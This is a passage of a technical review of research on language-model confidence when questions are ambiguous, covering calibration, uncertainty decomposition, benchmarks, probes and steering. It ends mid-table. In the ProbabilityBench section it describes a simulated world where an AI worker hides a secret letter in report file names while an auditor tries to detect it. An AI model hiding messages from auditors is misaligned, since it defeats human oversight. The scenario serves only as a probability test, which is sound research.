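Correcting a model's confidence with majority labels can make its calibration worse. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, trained a small classifier on artificial data in which labels were split 70 to 30 across a third of the area the classes covered. Temperature scaling with majority labels cut the expected calibration error against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the error against randomly drawn labels from 6.26% to 9.64%. The correction raised confidence on the ambiguous cases because it always counted the majority label as right.

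The remedy is to fit the correction to the votes. On four benchmarks, the best such method reduced the error measured against randomly drawn votes by 55% to 87% compared with ordinary temperature scaling. Two of the benchmarks, both medical, used synthetic votes. A simpler version did as well with one randomly chosen vote per item as with the full vote shares, so a developer doesn't need 100 votes per item.

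Tao and colleagues also prove that the error of majority-label calibration can't shrink as disagreement grows. The proof assumes that a model's confidence is roughly independent of how much people disagree, so it isn't evidence that confidence fails to track disagreement.

Newer models reason before they answer, which might help them consider more than one answer to a disputed item. Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested seven open-weight reasoning models on ChaosNLI and read their option probabilities before and after the reasoning. They measured the gap between these probabilities and the human votes with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence fell slightly in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset. On the part of ChaosNLI with the largest gap, the average over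 the seven models fell from 0.134 to 0.121.

The researchers then gave each model the reasoning that another model had written. On one dataset, the choice of reasoning text accounted for 99.5% of the variation in accuracy. It accounted for only 8.7% of the variation in the gap between the model's probabilities and people's votes, while the choice of model reading the text accounted for 83.3%. The reasoning thus largely determined which answer ranked first, but the probabilities of the alternatives depended mostly on the model. These are averages over whole datasets, so they don't show whether a model spreads its probability more widely on the items that divide people most.

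Asking a model directly what share of people would choose each answer seems to work better than inferring the shares from the model's own answers. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compared the two approaches in 120 settings. The distributions models stated in words matched the human votes significantly better than those estimated from repeated samples, while sampling predicted the majority label better. However, predicting how people will vote is different from being unsure. A model can report a 60-to-40 split with complete confidence and still answer the question itself as if nobody disputed it.

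### Outcomes in survey data

Some questions don't give enough facts to determine the answer. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) introduced Folktexts, a software package that turns US census records into such questions. One task describes a person by ten features, such as age and occupation, and asks whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. People with the same features have different incomes, so even an ideal model would often have to give a probability far from both 0 and 1.

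The researchers either read the probability from those the model assigned to the letters of two answer options, one for each income range, or asked the model to write it as a number. Here are some results from their 17 models, with XGBoost, a conventional statistical model trained on 1.5 million census records, for comparison. AUROC here measures how well each model distinguishes high earners from the rest.

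| Model | ECE, option letters | ECE, written number | AUROC, option letters | AUROC, written number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, base | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, instruction-tuned | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| XGBoost | 0.00 | – | 0.90 | – |

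When scores came from the probabilities of option letters, base models scored too close to 0.5 and instruction-tuned models too close to 0 or 1. The base version of Llama 3 70B was underconfident by 0.07 on average, and the tuned version was overconfident by 0.22, although both ranked people equally well. GPT-4o mini did far better when it wrote a number, so a model can estimate how uncertain an outcome is fairly well even when the probabilities of its option letters don't reflect it.

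One experiment directly tests whether confidence tracks ambiguity. Cruz and colleagues gave Mixtral 8x7B only a person's place of birth and race, then added two more features at a time. Both the base and tuned versions of the model were less confident when they had fewer features, as they should be. But the tuned version was overconfident, and its scores remained polarised at every stage, with a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.41, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 for the base version.

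Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, used the same software on 31 datasets from finance, medicine and other fields. With option letters, the median ECE was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B. On many datasets the scores were too high or too low for nearly everyone, which is a different fault from overconfidence. If half of the people in a group default on a loan and the model gives each of them a 75% risk, it looks too confident, but its mistake is that it overestimates how common defaults are. It may still rank the borrowers well. Scores nearer to 0 or 1 tended to be more accurate, especially on datasets where the model was already good at the task.

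Census data gives one outcome per person, so researchers can check the average over people with similar scores but not the probability for any single person.

### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

Factual questions with several right answers have no natural electorate and no survey. For these, Tomov and colleagues estimate the reference distribution by counting how often a large body of text states each answer. Write $p^*$ for the reference distribution and $p$ for the model's own distribution over answers, once answers with the same meaning have been grouped together. Total uncertainty then splits exactly into two parts:

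$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\log p(y)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\log p^*(y)}_{H(p^*)\text{, aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\sum_y p^*(y)\log\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p)\text{, epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric part is the entropy of the reference distribution, which depends only on the question. The epistemic part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from the reference, which is zero only if the two distributions match. The logarithms here are natural, so an even split between two answers has an entropy of 0.69 nats, equal to the 1 bit in the previous section.

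Suppose we ask a model to name one component of the fire triangle, the three things a fire needs, and it gives heat, fuel and oxygen a probability of 1/3 each. In the counts by Tomov and colleagues, the true shares are 35%, 36% and 29%, which the table below rounds to a third each. We then ask the same model which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack, and it gives 1/3 each to the correct answer, insulin, and two wrong ones, cortisol and dopamine.

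| | Fire triangle | Missing hormone |
|---|---|---|
| Model's distribution | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Reference distribution | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Entropy of the model's distribution | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Aleatoric part | 1.10 | 0 |
| Epistemic part | 0 | 1.10 |
| Total | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The model's answer about fire is perfect, while its answer about diabetes is a blind guess among three hormones. The model gives the same three probabilities in both cases, so MaxProb, entropy and every other score calculated from them are also the same.

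This holds for any prediction and any score. Let $p$ be a model's distribution over K answers, and let $f(p)$ be a score calculated from it.

- If $p^* = p$, then $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p) = 0$.
- If $p^*$ puts everything on the answer that the model rates lowest, then $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p) = -\log p_{\min} \ge \log K$, because the smallest of K probabilities is at most 1/K.

The score $f(p)$ is the same in both cases, so it can't reveal which one holds. Statisticians call this non-identifiability.

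The proof covers only scores computed from the prediction alone, and a question's wording often provides more information. For example, "Name one component" strongly suggests that there are several. The proof also shows what can happen on a single question, not what usually happens. If a model gives insulin a probability of 0.98, the unfavourable case requires the truth to be the answer to which it gave the lowest probability, which should be rare for a good model. A score could therefore still be a useful clue on most questions, but experiments are needed to find out whether it is.

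The name "epistemic uncertainty" can also mislead, because the epistemic part measures how wrong a distribution is and is largest for confident mistakes. On the diabetes question, a model that assigns a probability of 0.98 to cortisol and 0.01 to insulin has a KL divergence of 4.61, four times that of the blind guess, even though its uncertainty is low.

### Why entropy works when there is one right answer

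If a question has a single right answer, the aleatoric part is zero and the epistemic part is $-\log p(\text{correct answer})$. A spread-out prediction must then be a poor one. For example, if there are three possible answers and the entropy is at least 1.0, no answer has a probability above about 0.55. This includes the correct answer, so the epistemic part (the KL divergence) is at least about $-\log 0.55$, or 0.60.

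A model can have low entropy and still be wrong, but a model that is accurate on average can't make this mistake often. Suppose that on half of all questions the model gives one answer a probability of at least 0.90. When that answer is wrong, the correct one has a probability of at most 0.10, so the KL divergence is at least 2.30. If the average KL divergence over all questions is 0.23, at most 10% of all questions can be confident mistakes, which is 20% of the confident answers. This limit falls as the model's average divergence falls.

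Both arguments fail when a question has several right answers. High entropy may then match the reference, and low entropy may mean that the model is leaving out valid answers.

Tomov and colleagues extend the argument to ensembles, which compare the predictions of several models. Their measure is the mutual information,

$$\mathrm{MI} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H(p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the prediction of model i and $\bar p$ is the average over all M models. It is high when each model is sure of itself but the models disagree, which people usually take as a sign of ignorance. But suppose that one model always answers heat, another fuel and a third oxygen. The mutual information is 1.10, the highest possible for three answers, and yet the average prediction matches the reference perfectly. The disagreement isn't meaningless, since each model on its own is badly wrong about the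 shares. It just doesn't measure the error of the average.

### The experiment on MAQA* and AmbigQA*

To test this on real questions, Tomov and colleagues added reference distributions to two existing datasets, MAQA, whose questions have several answers, and AmbigQA. They reworded each question to ask for one answer and searched English Wikipedia for passages that mention both a keyword from the question and a candidate answer. A language model then checked whether each passage states the fact. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they counted 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives shares of 67% and 33%. They dropped any question that had an answer with no passages. This left 468 questions in MAQA* and 2,553 in AmbigQA*, the new versions of the datasets.

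The study tested three families of uncertainty estimators on six models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. The first family measures how much a model's answers vary. Its best-known member, semantic entropy, samples many answers (30 in this study), groups them by meaning and calculates the entropy over the groups. The second family trains a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activations. The third is the mutual information of an ensemble, here made up of the three different models.

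The concordance score measures how well an estimator ranks questions by their true KL divergence:

$$P\big(\text{estimate}_i > \text{estimate}_j \;\big|\; \mathrm{KL}_i > \mathrm{KL}_j\big)$$

Suppose three questions have KL divergences of 0.1, 0.5 and 2.0, and the estimator gives them 0.3, 1.0 and 0.8. It ranks two of the three pairs correctly, so it scores 0.67. Guessing would score 0.50 on average. The table shows the scores for the base version of Gemma 3 12B, using TriviaQA for the questions that supposedly have one right answer.

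| Estimator | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Linear probe | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Two-layer probe | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Ensemble mutual information | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

The other models gave similar results. Across all six, semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.91 on TriviaQA, 0.52 to 0.59 on MAQA* and 0.57 to 0.67 on AmbigQA*.

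The paper describes performance on the ambiguous datasets as close to random, but this is truer of MAQA* than of AmbigQA*. When the researchers used Gemma's semantic entropy only to predict whether the KL divergence was above 0.41, its AUROC was 0.78 on AmbigQA* and 0.54 on MAQA*. They attribute the better result to the many AmbigQA* questions where one answer has nearly all of the reference share, so these behave like ordinary questions.

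### Confounded, or blind to ambiguity?

These scores don't show whether the models' uncertainty responds to ambiguity, because the experiment judges estimators on how well they detect ignorance. If a model matched the reference on every question except for small random errors, its entropy would follow ambiguity almost perfectly. But that entropy would barely indicate which errors were larger, so the model's concordance score could be close to 0.50. A low score is therefore expected both from a model that handles ambiguity very well and from one that handles it badly.

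Results for different sizes of Gemma 3 suggest that something like this happens in practice. Here are the concordance scores for semantic entropy:

| Gemma 3 model | TriviaQA | MAQA* |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 4B | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 12B | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| 27B | 0.93 | 0.52 |

The larger models matched the reference distributions better, yet their entropy was a worse guide to their errors on MAQA*. Tomov and colleagues explain that a small model often knows none of the answers and scatters its guesses, so a wide spread indicates ignorance. In a larger model, more of the spread comes from knowing several valid answers. They also found that on the most ambiguous questions, many estimators assigned lower uncertainty to predictions with larger errors. This makes sense if the correct distribution is nearly even, because a narrow prediction is then wrong.

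By contrast, the instruction-tuned models' entropy fell to almost zero on most questions, even ambiguous ones, and their average KL divergence was substantially higher than that of the base models. This pattern is better evidence of a failure to track ambiguity than any of the concordance scores, and it resembles the polarised income predictions in the census study.

A more direct test is whether a model's entropy distinguishes ambiguous questions from clear ones. Staliūnaitė and colleagues measured this for Llama 3.1 8B on AmbigQA, and semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.54. But this test is also confounded, in the opposite direction, because the model's entropy is also high on clear questions it can't answer, which hides any effect of ambiguity. Isolating the effect would require using only questions whose answers the model demonstrably knows, or comparing matched versions of one question,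 like the triplets described earlier.

The study that introduced MAQA seems to contradict this. According to Staliūnaitė and colleagues' summary, entropy and response consistency remained robust on questions with several answers, while stated confidence got significantly worse. The results probably differ because that study asked models to list all the valid answers at once. A model that knows all three components of the fire triangle can give the same list every time, so variation between lists is a sign of ignorance, much as variation between single answers is on an ordinary question.

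### Is Wikipedia a fair reference?

The counts behind MAQA* and AmbigQA* are fairly stable. Two other text collections gave similar distributions, and when Tomov and colleagues allowed for errors in the counts, the uncertainty estimators scored slightly worse. It is less clear why a model's probabilities should match how often facts appear in Wikipedia.

The researchers argue that a model trained on unlimited text would reproduce the frequencies in that text, though they acknowledge that nobody has shown this for language models. Matching those frequencies is a reasonable target for a base model. It is less reasonable for a chatbot, which developers train to be useful rather than to imitate the mix of facts in its training text. In one of the paper's examples, Elsa isn't a better answer than Anna just because more passages mention her. In another, which asks what medication to take for type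 2 diabetes, how often the text names a drug is a poor substitute for medical advice.

A chatbot that always answers "Elsa" is always right, but the benchmark treats it as partly ignorant. The researchers give missing answers a probability of 0.01 to avoid dividing by zero, so its KL divergence is

$$0.67\log\frac{0.67}{1} + 0.33\log\frac{0.33}{0.01} \approx 0.89.$$

A model would get the same score on a question with one right answer if it gave that answer a probability of only 0.41. The chatbot may well have learned that Anna is a valid answer but usually give another valid one. Some of the epistemic error measured in instruction-tuned models may therefore come from a harmless tendency to give the same valid answer every time.

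A simulation avoids the dispute about the reference because its designers set the true probabilities. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, wrote short case descriptions from three made-up worlds, about peer review, credit risk and a leak of secret information. In the last of these, an AI worker creates a 16-letter file name for each report and, half of the time, hides a secret letter at a fixed position in it. An auditor knows only that the secret letter is one of m possible letters, and sees one of those m at the relevant position. This always happens if the worker hid the letter there, and happens by chance with probability m/26 if not, so

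$$P(\text{hidden}) = \frac{1}{1 + m/26} = \frac{26}{26 + m}.$$

The probability is 0.96 if the auditor knows the exact letter, 0.87 if there are four candidates, and 0.76 if there are eight. The rest of the description stays the same and we know exactly how far confidence should fall, so this would make a good perturbation test.

Dai and colleagues compared 16 recent models only at the middle level of difficulty, so the comparison doesn't show whether the models' probabilities fall by the right amount as difficulty increases. Each model saw 25 solved cases before it answered. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest in the other two worlds. More examples didn't always help. In peer review, the KL divergence of the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 0.199 with no examples to 0.411 with 50. The models have to learn the rules of an invented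 world from a few cases, so a poor score may reflect slow learning more than difficulty expressing uncertainty.

### Confidence when several answers are correct

Whether a model's one answer is correct often matters more to a user than whether its probabilities match a reference. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this called MACE, with 12,000 factual questions that each have one, two, four or six correct answers. Questions with different numbers of answers use the same templates. For example, one template asks for a person who received a certain award between two years, and a wider range of years allows more correct answers.

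The table shows accuracy and average confidence for Llama 3.1 70B, in per cent.

| | 1 answer | 2 answers | 4 answers | 6 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Agreement among samples | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| P(True) | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| Stated confidence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

Agreement among samples is close to accuracy when a question has one correct answer, but 26 points below it when there are six. With six, the model gets more questions right but appears less confident, because its samples are split among the correct answers. Its stated confidence hardly changes, and the gap between stated confidence and accuracy narrows from 47 points to 31 only because the questions get easier.

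Wang and colleagues treat the drop in agreement as a failure of calibration, which it is if agreement is used to judge whether an answer is right. But the drop is also some of the best evidence that the spread of a model's answers responds to ambiguity. Ignorance probably doesn't explain it, because accuracy rose at the same time. Agreement fell by 15.4 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama but only 5.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter version, which presumably knew fewer of the valid answers. The spread still doesn't fully reflect the ambiguity, because agreement stayed above the roughly 17% expected of a model that knew all six answers and had no favourite.

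Mixing questions with different numbers of answers makes confidence less useful for spotting errors. The AUROC of agreement among samples fell from 0.802 on the questions with one answer to 0.753 on the full mixture. The AUROC of the generated text's probability fell further, from 0.809 to 0.738.

The proposed remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the sampled answers instead of relying on the most common one. Suppose a model is asked for an over-the-counter headache drug and gives acetaminophen a probability of 0.50 and ibuprofen 0.40. Its confidence in the top answer is only 0.50, but the sum is 0.90. A model that doesn't know the answer tends to produce many different answers with tiny probabilities, and twenty of them at 0.02 each add up to only 0.40.

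The sum of the sampled answers' probabilities works as a confidence score only if it is not normalised. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 gave every question the same confidence and reduced the AUROC to 0.50. Normalising caused a similar problem in the example with Elvis Presley among the presidents.

On the full mixture, the sum had an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.753 for agreement among samples. On questions with one answer, it did about as well as the best existing methods. The paper describes the modest gain on the mixture as better calibration, but AUROC measures how well a score ranks answers.

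The sum is still calculated from the model's own probabilities, so the proof applies to it too. If a model gives 0.45 to each of two names for the third president of Botswana, the sum is again 0.90, but at most one of the names is right. The sum therefore can't distinguish two correct answers from one correct answer and one plausible mistake. The method still works on average because wrong guesses usually vary more than right answers do.

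To make that distinction, a system needs other information about the question. Staliūnaitė and colleagues used labels that mark questions as ambiguous or clear. They trained a separate error predictor for each kind, so that the system could rely on uncertainty for clear questions and discount it for ambiguous ones. For some measures of uncertainty, adding information about ambiguity raised the prediction rejection ratio by more than 10 points, and there were gains even on TriviaQA.

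## Whether models represent ambiguity internally, and training them to use it

A model's answer probabilities can't separate ambiguity from ignorance. Before the model computes them, each of its layers produces a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers, for every token in the question. These numbers could encode that the question has two readings even if the model then answers with full confidence.

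One way to look for such information is with a linear probe, a small classifier that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a learned weight, adds a constant and turns the total into a probability. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, (3, 1) for "Who was the first president?" and (1, 2) for the version that names the United States. With weights of 1 and −1 and a constant of −1, the totals are 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and 1 − 2 − 1 = −2. The probe then gives the first question a 73% chance of being ambiguous and the second a 12% chance.

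Another way is to subtract the average hidden state of clear questions from the average for ambiguous ones. If a second ambiguous question has the hidden state (5, 3) and a second clear one has (3, 2), the averages are (4, 2) for ambiguous questions and (2, 2) for clear ones, and the difference is (2, 0). This difference in means is a direction in which only the first number changes. Researchers can measure how far a new question's hidden state lies along it. They can also add it to a hidden state, which is called steering, and see whether the model behaves differently.

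Both methods pick up any difference between the two groups. If the clear questions are all longer than the ambiguous ones, a perfect score may show only that hidden states reflect length.

### An early test on ordinary text

Ignorance and inherent uncertainty also occur in ordinary text. Only one continuation of "Vänern is the largest lake in" is right, so a model that is unsure how to continue lacks knowledge. Many continuations of "Vänern is" are fine. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) labelled such cases by running a small model and a much larger one on the same text. They counted the small model's uncertainty as ignorance if only the small model was unsure, and as inherent if both were.

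A linear probe on the hidden states of LLaMA 7B predicted the kind of uncertainty with an AUROC of 0.94. The researchers compared only tokens where the small model was about equally unsure, so its entropy alone scored only 0.54. They also balanced the immediately preceding tokens between the two kinds. A probe trained on Wikipedia still scored 0.82 on computer code. The proof in the previous section doesn't rule out this result, because hidden states contain more information than the final probabilities.

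However, these scores leave out borderline cases. Including them lowered accuracy in one comparison from the high 80s to about 75%. The larger model also has gaps in its knowledge, so any fact neither model knew counted as inherent uncertainty.

Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs no probe. They showed the model a possible continuation as a hint, then repeated the original text. A model should tend to copy the hint if it is uncertain because it lacks a fact, but not if it is uncertain because many continuations are valid. The method had an AUROC of up to 0.71 with LLaMA 7B, but it failed on the Pythia models.

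### Clarified questions are usually longer

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, trained probes to tell AmbigQA questions from their clarified rewrites. The probes were right 91% to 95% of the time on three open-weight models. One to three of the numbers in a hidden state, which the paper calls neurons, were almost enough to make this distinction. Steering only three of these neurons made Llama 3.1 8B abstain on 52% of a set of ambiguous questions it had previously answered.

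But a clarified question usually has extra words, and Zhang and colleagues averaged the hidden states over all the tokens in a question, which can make its length easy to detect. Their single ambiguity neuron in Mistral 7B is number 2070, and *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the model has abnormally large values in this same dimension. *House of Cards* (2024) found that in an earlier version of the model these values occur at the start-of-text marker or, if there is none, at the first delimiter.

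If one token has a value of 200 at this position and the others are near zero, the average is 20 for a 10-token question and about 17 for a 12-token question. The ambiguity neuron may therefore reflect question length. This inference rests on the matching position, and comparing questions of equal length would test it.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues make a related criticism. They note that the rewrites differ systematically from the originals in surface form, and that the signal peaks in early layers, which mostly deal with wording. The probes did transfer well between AmbigQA and a similar dataset, and they labelled at least 88% of 1,000 TriviaQA questions as clear. But clarification adds words in both AmbigQA and the similar dataset, and trivia questions are often long too, so the probes may be detecting length.

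The steering direction may represent declining to answer rather than ambiguity, because the researchers derived it by comparing clear questions with ambiguous ones that the model had declined.

The problem is more severe in *Mind the Ambiguity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a medical study. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite exam questions as vague, everyday ones by leaving out details, using less precise words or adding a mild contradiction. Two people checked 200 of the rewrites and judged 96% of them ambiguous. A linear probe on the hidden state of the prompt's last token distinguished vague questions from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.89 to 1.00 across four models and three sets of questions, compared with 0.45 to 0.62 for semantic entropy. The probe was also at least about nine times as fast, because it didn't need repeated samples.

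In the paper's example, the clear question has 95 words and gives the patient's temperature, blood pressure and pulse, while the vague version has 37 words and omits these figures. A probe could tell them apart by length or by their clinical language, and the paper reports no control for either. The probe also worked on exams it hadn't trained on, but GPT-4o had written the vague versions of those questions too, from the same instructions.

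Liu and colleagues then tested whether the probe could improve answers. Whenever it flagged a question, they substituted the clear version, as if the user had supplied the missing details. Accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points on average. But every question in this test was vague, so a system that always asked for clarification would presumably have done at least as well. The experiment shows that supplying missing details helps, but it doesn't measure how often the probe would flag clear questions and bother users needlessly.

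### Questions from the same source

A fairer test compares questions that people wrote in similar circumstances. CREPE, the forum-based benchmark mentioned earlier, allows this because about a quarter of its questions rest on a false premise. AmbigQA also works if the test compares original questions that annotators called ambiguous with original questions they called clear. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B. The confidence column uses semantic entropy for the medical questions and AmbigQA, and a classifier trained on answer probabilities for the other two.

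| Questions compared | Hidden states | Confidence | Asking the model | Question's words alone | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions and vague rewrites | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.75 | – | Liu and colleagues |
| SelfAware: answerable and unanswerable, from different sources | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.87 | Wagner |
| CREPE: sound and false premises, from one forum | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.59 | Wagner |
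| AmbigQA: clear and ambiguous originals | 0.73 | 0.54 | – | – | Staliūnaitė and colleagues |

The near-perfect scores disappear when both groups come from the same source. For AmbigQA, an AUROC of 0.73 corresponds to classifying about two in three questions correctly, if both groups have bell-shaped scores with equal spread. On the same model, the probes that compared AmbigQA questions with their rewrites were 91% accurate. The two studies used different hidden states, but the size of the gap suggests that much of those probes' accuracy came from differences introduced by the rewriting.

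Some signal remains on CREPE, though, where hidden states identified unanswerable questions better than either the model's confidence or the question's words. Wagner found the same in all five models tested. The difference in means did slightly better than the trained probe, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.78. A probe trained only on SelfAware scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, so the two kinds of unanswerable question seem to share something besides their wording.

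Wagner also checked whether the probe was merely detecting hard questions. Wagner trained one version only on unanswerable questions and questions that the model had answered correctly. This version still separated answerable questions that the model had got wrong from unanswerable ones, with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98. This is good evidence against difficulty as the explanation, but it comes from SelfAware, where a question's wording alone reveals a lot about whether it is answerable.

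Neither SelfAware nor CREPE tests whether a question has several readings. A question with a false premise is closer to one with no answer, because the proper response is a correction. AmbigQA does test for several readings, but the study reports no score for predicting ambiguity from the question's words alone. That score matters because the RoBERTa classifier described earlier detected ambiguity fairly well without using a language model's answers. A model computes its hidden states from the question's text, so a probe trained on them can detect much of what a text classifier detects. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the model uses this information.

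### Using a probe to decide when to object

If the model doesn't use the information unprompted, an outside system can. In an experiment by Wagner, Llama 3.1 8B explicitly contested none of 120 false premises under an ordinary prompt. When prompted to point out false assumptions, it contested 74% of the false premises, but it also objected to 57% of 120 sound questions. For example, it claimed that Neosporin is not an antibiotic.

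Wagner then used a probe to choose which 35% of the questions would get this instruction. The model contested 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions, compared with 26% and 20% when the choice was random. Since there were equal numbers of each, the share of objections directed at false premises rose from 56% to 75%. This improvement is well short of the paper's claim that precision "roughly triples". More than half of the false premises still went uncontested, and an objection to a false premise can itself be wrong.

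### Adding ambiguity to error prediction

The separate error predictors that Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained for ambiguous and clear questions are written here as $E_a$ and $E_u$. Because a deployed system has no human labels, the researchers also trained a model to predict the probability $\hat a$ that a question is ambiguous, and used it to combine the two:

$$\text{error score} = (1 - \hat a)\,E_u + \hat a\,E_a$$

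Suppose a model's samples disagree. $E_u$ gives a score of 2 because disagreement on a clear question suggests a mistake, while $E_a$ gives −1 because disagreement on an ambiguous question is normal. If $\hat a$ is 0.7, the combined score is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.1, so the system is much less likely to reject the answer than it would be using $E_u$ alone.

The table shows prediction rejection ratios for Qwen3 14B, where higher is better. The labels for AmbigQA come from human annotators and those for TriviaQA from another language model.

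| Dataset and uncertainty measure | No ambiguity signal | With labels | With predicted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| AmbigQA, all six measures | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| TriviaQA, all six measures | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |
| TriviaQA, mutual information from repeated prompting | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |

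The gains are large for some single measures but small when the system already has all six. The predictions often help more than the labels used to train the predictor. The researchers suggest that a probability is more informative than a yes-or-no label, which may be part of the reason. But that probably can't explain the last row, where the labels added nothing and the predictions nearly tripled the score. The predictions there must contain other information about errors, perhaps how hard a question is.

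The source of that information is also unclear. One part of the paper lists hidden states among the inputs to the ambiguity predictor, while another lists only measures of uncertainty. The researchers also chose their settings using the same AmbigQA and TriviaQA questions they used for the final scores, and they acknowledge that this may make the results too optimistic.

### Steering towards ambiguity

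Another approach is to try to change the model's own confidence instead of adding a separate predictor. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, began with 907 pairs of sentences from AmbiEnt, such as "John and Anna are married" and "John and Anna are married to each other". They asked each model whether the sentence was ambiguous and recorded its hidden state near the end of the prompt. The difference between the mean hidden states for ambiguous and unambiguous sentences gave one direction for each of four types of ambiguity, such as words with two meanings and sentences with two possible structures.

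A direction found this way might represent the answer "yes" instead of ambiguity. The researchers therefore measured whether steering had more effect on ambiguous sentences than on clear ones. For a sentence s, let

$$\psi(s) = \log P(\text{Yes} \mid s) - \log P(\text{No} \mid s),$$

where "Yes" means that the sentence is ambiguous. The steering effect $\Delta(s)$ is the value of ψ after adding the direction minus its value after subtracting it, and selectivity is

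$$\underbrace{\text{average } \Delta(s)}_{\text{ambiguous sentences}} - \underbrace{\text{average } \Delta(s)}_{\text{clear sentences}}.$$

Suppose adding and subtracting the direction gives ψ values of 1.2 and 0.2 for "John and Anna are married", an effect of 1.0. If the values for the clarified sentence are −0.9 and −1.3, the effect is 0.4 and the selectivity is 0.6. A direction that only made "yes" more likely would shift both sentences equally and have a selectivity of zero.

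Selectivity was highest in the early to middle layers, but the paper describes the effect as weak. The pairs are better controlled than the medical questions because they differ by only a few words. Some clarifications add no words, such as changing "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" to "I'm worried the cat was hit by a car". But many make the sentence longer, and the paper doesn't test for length separately.

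Steering can make a model doubt a clear question and invent a fact to justify the doubt. In one example, a model was asked when the current Dalai Lama was born, and it answered 1935 with a confidence of 5 out of 5. After the researchers added an ambiguity direction, it called the question slightly ambiguous and lowered its confidence to 4. It justified this by falsely claiming that the 14th Dalai Lama had already chosen a successor, born in 1965.

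Steering did not reliably improve calibration. On Llama 3.3 70B, the ambiguity directions did not consistently outperform 20 random ones. The strength selected for the answer probabilities was 200%, meaning the added vector was twice as long as a typical hidden state.

### DART

Nikas and colleagues then used the directions in training. Their method, DART, builds on LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to a model's weights. For each training question, it minimises

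$$\mathcal{L} = (1 - \lambda)\,\bigl(-\log p\bigr) + \lambda\,\bigl\lVert (I - P)(h - h_0)\bigr\rVert^2, \qquad \lambda = p,$$

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer.

- The term $-\log p$ is the ordinary training loss, which is large when the correct answer has a low probability.
- The difference $h - h_0$ is how much training has changed the hidden state at the chosen layer.
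- The matrix P keeps the part of this change that lies along the four ambiguity directions, and $I - P$ keeps the rest. Only the rest counts towards the loss.
- The weight λ shifts the emphasis from the ordinary loss to the limit on changes as the model becomes surer of the correct answer.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, the first of which is the ambiguity direction, and training has changed it by (0.5, 0.2). Only the 0.2 is penalized, and the penalty is 0.2² = 0.04. If p is 0.9, the loss is 0.1 × 0.105 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.047, mostly from the change outside the ambiguity direction. If p is 0.2, the loss is 0.8 × 1.609 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 1.296, nearly all of it from the wrong answer. Training therefore concentrates on questions the model gets wrong and stops pushing it to become more confident on those it gets right.

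The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B on AmbigQA. Calibration error here is a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't use bins. AUC-EURO measures how useful the confidence is for making decisions, and F1 measures the word overlap between the answer and an accepted answer.

| Method | Calibration error | AUC-EURO | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
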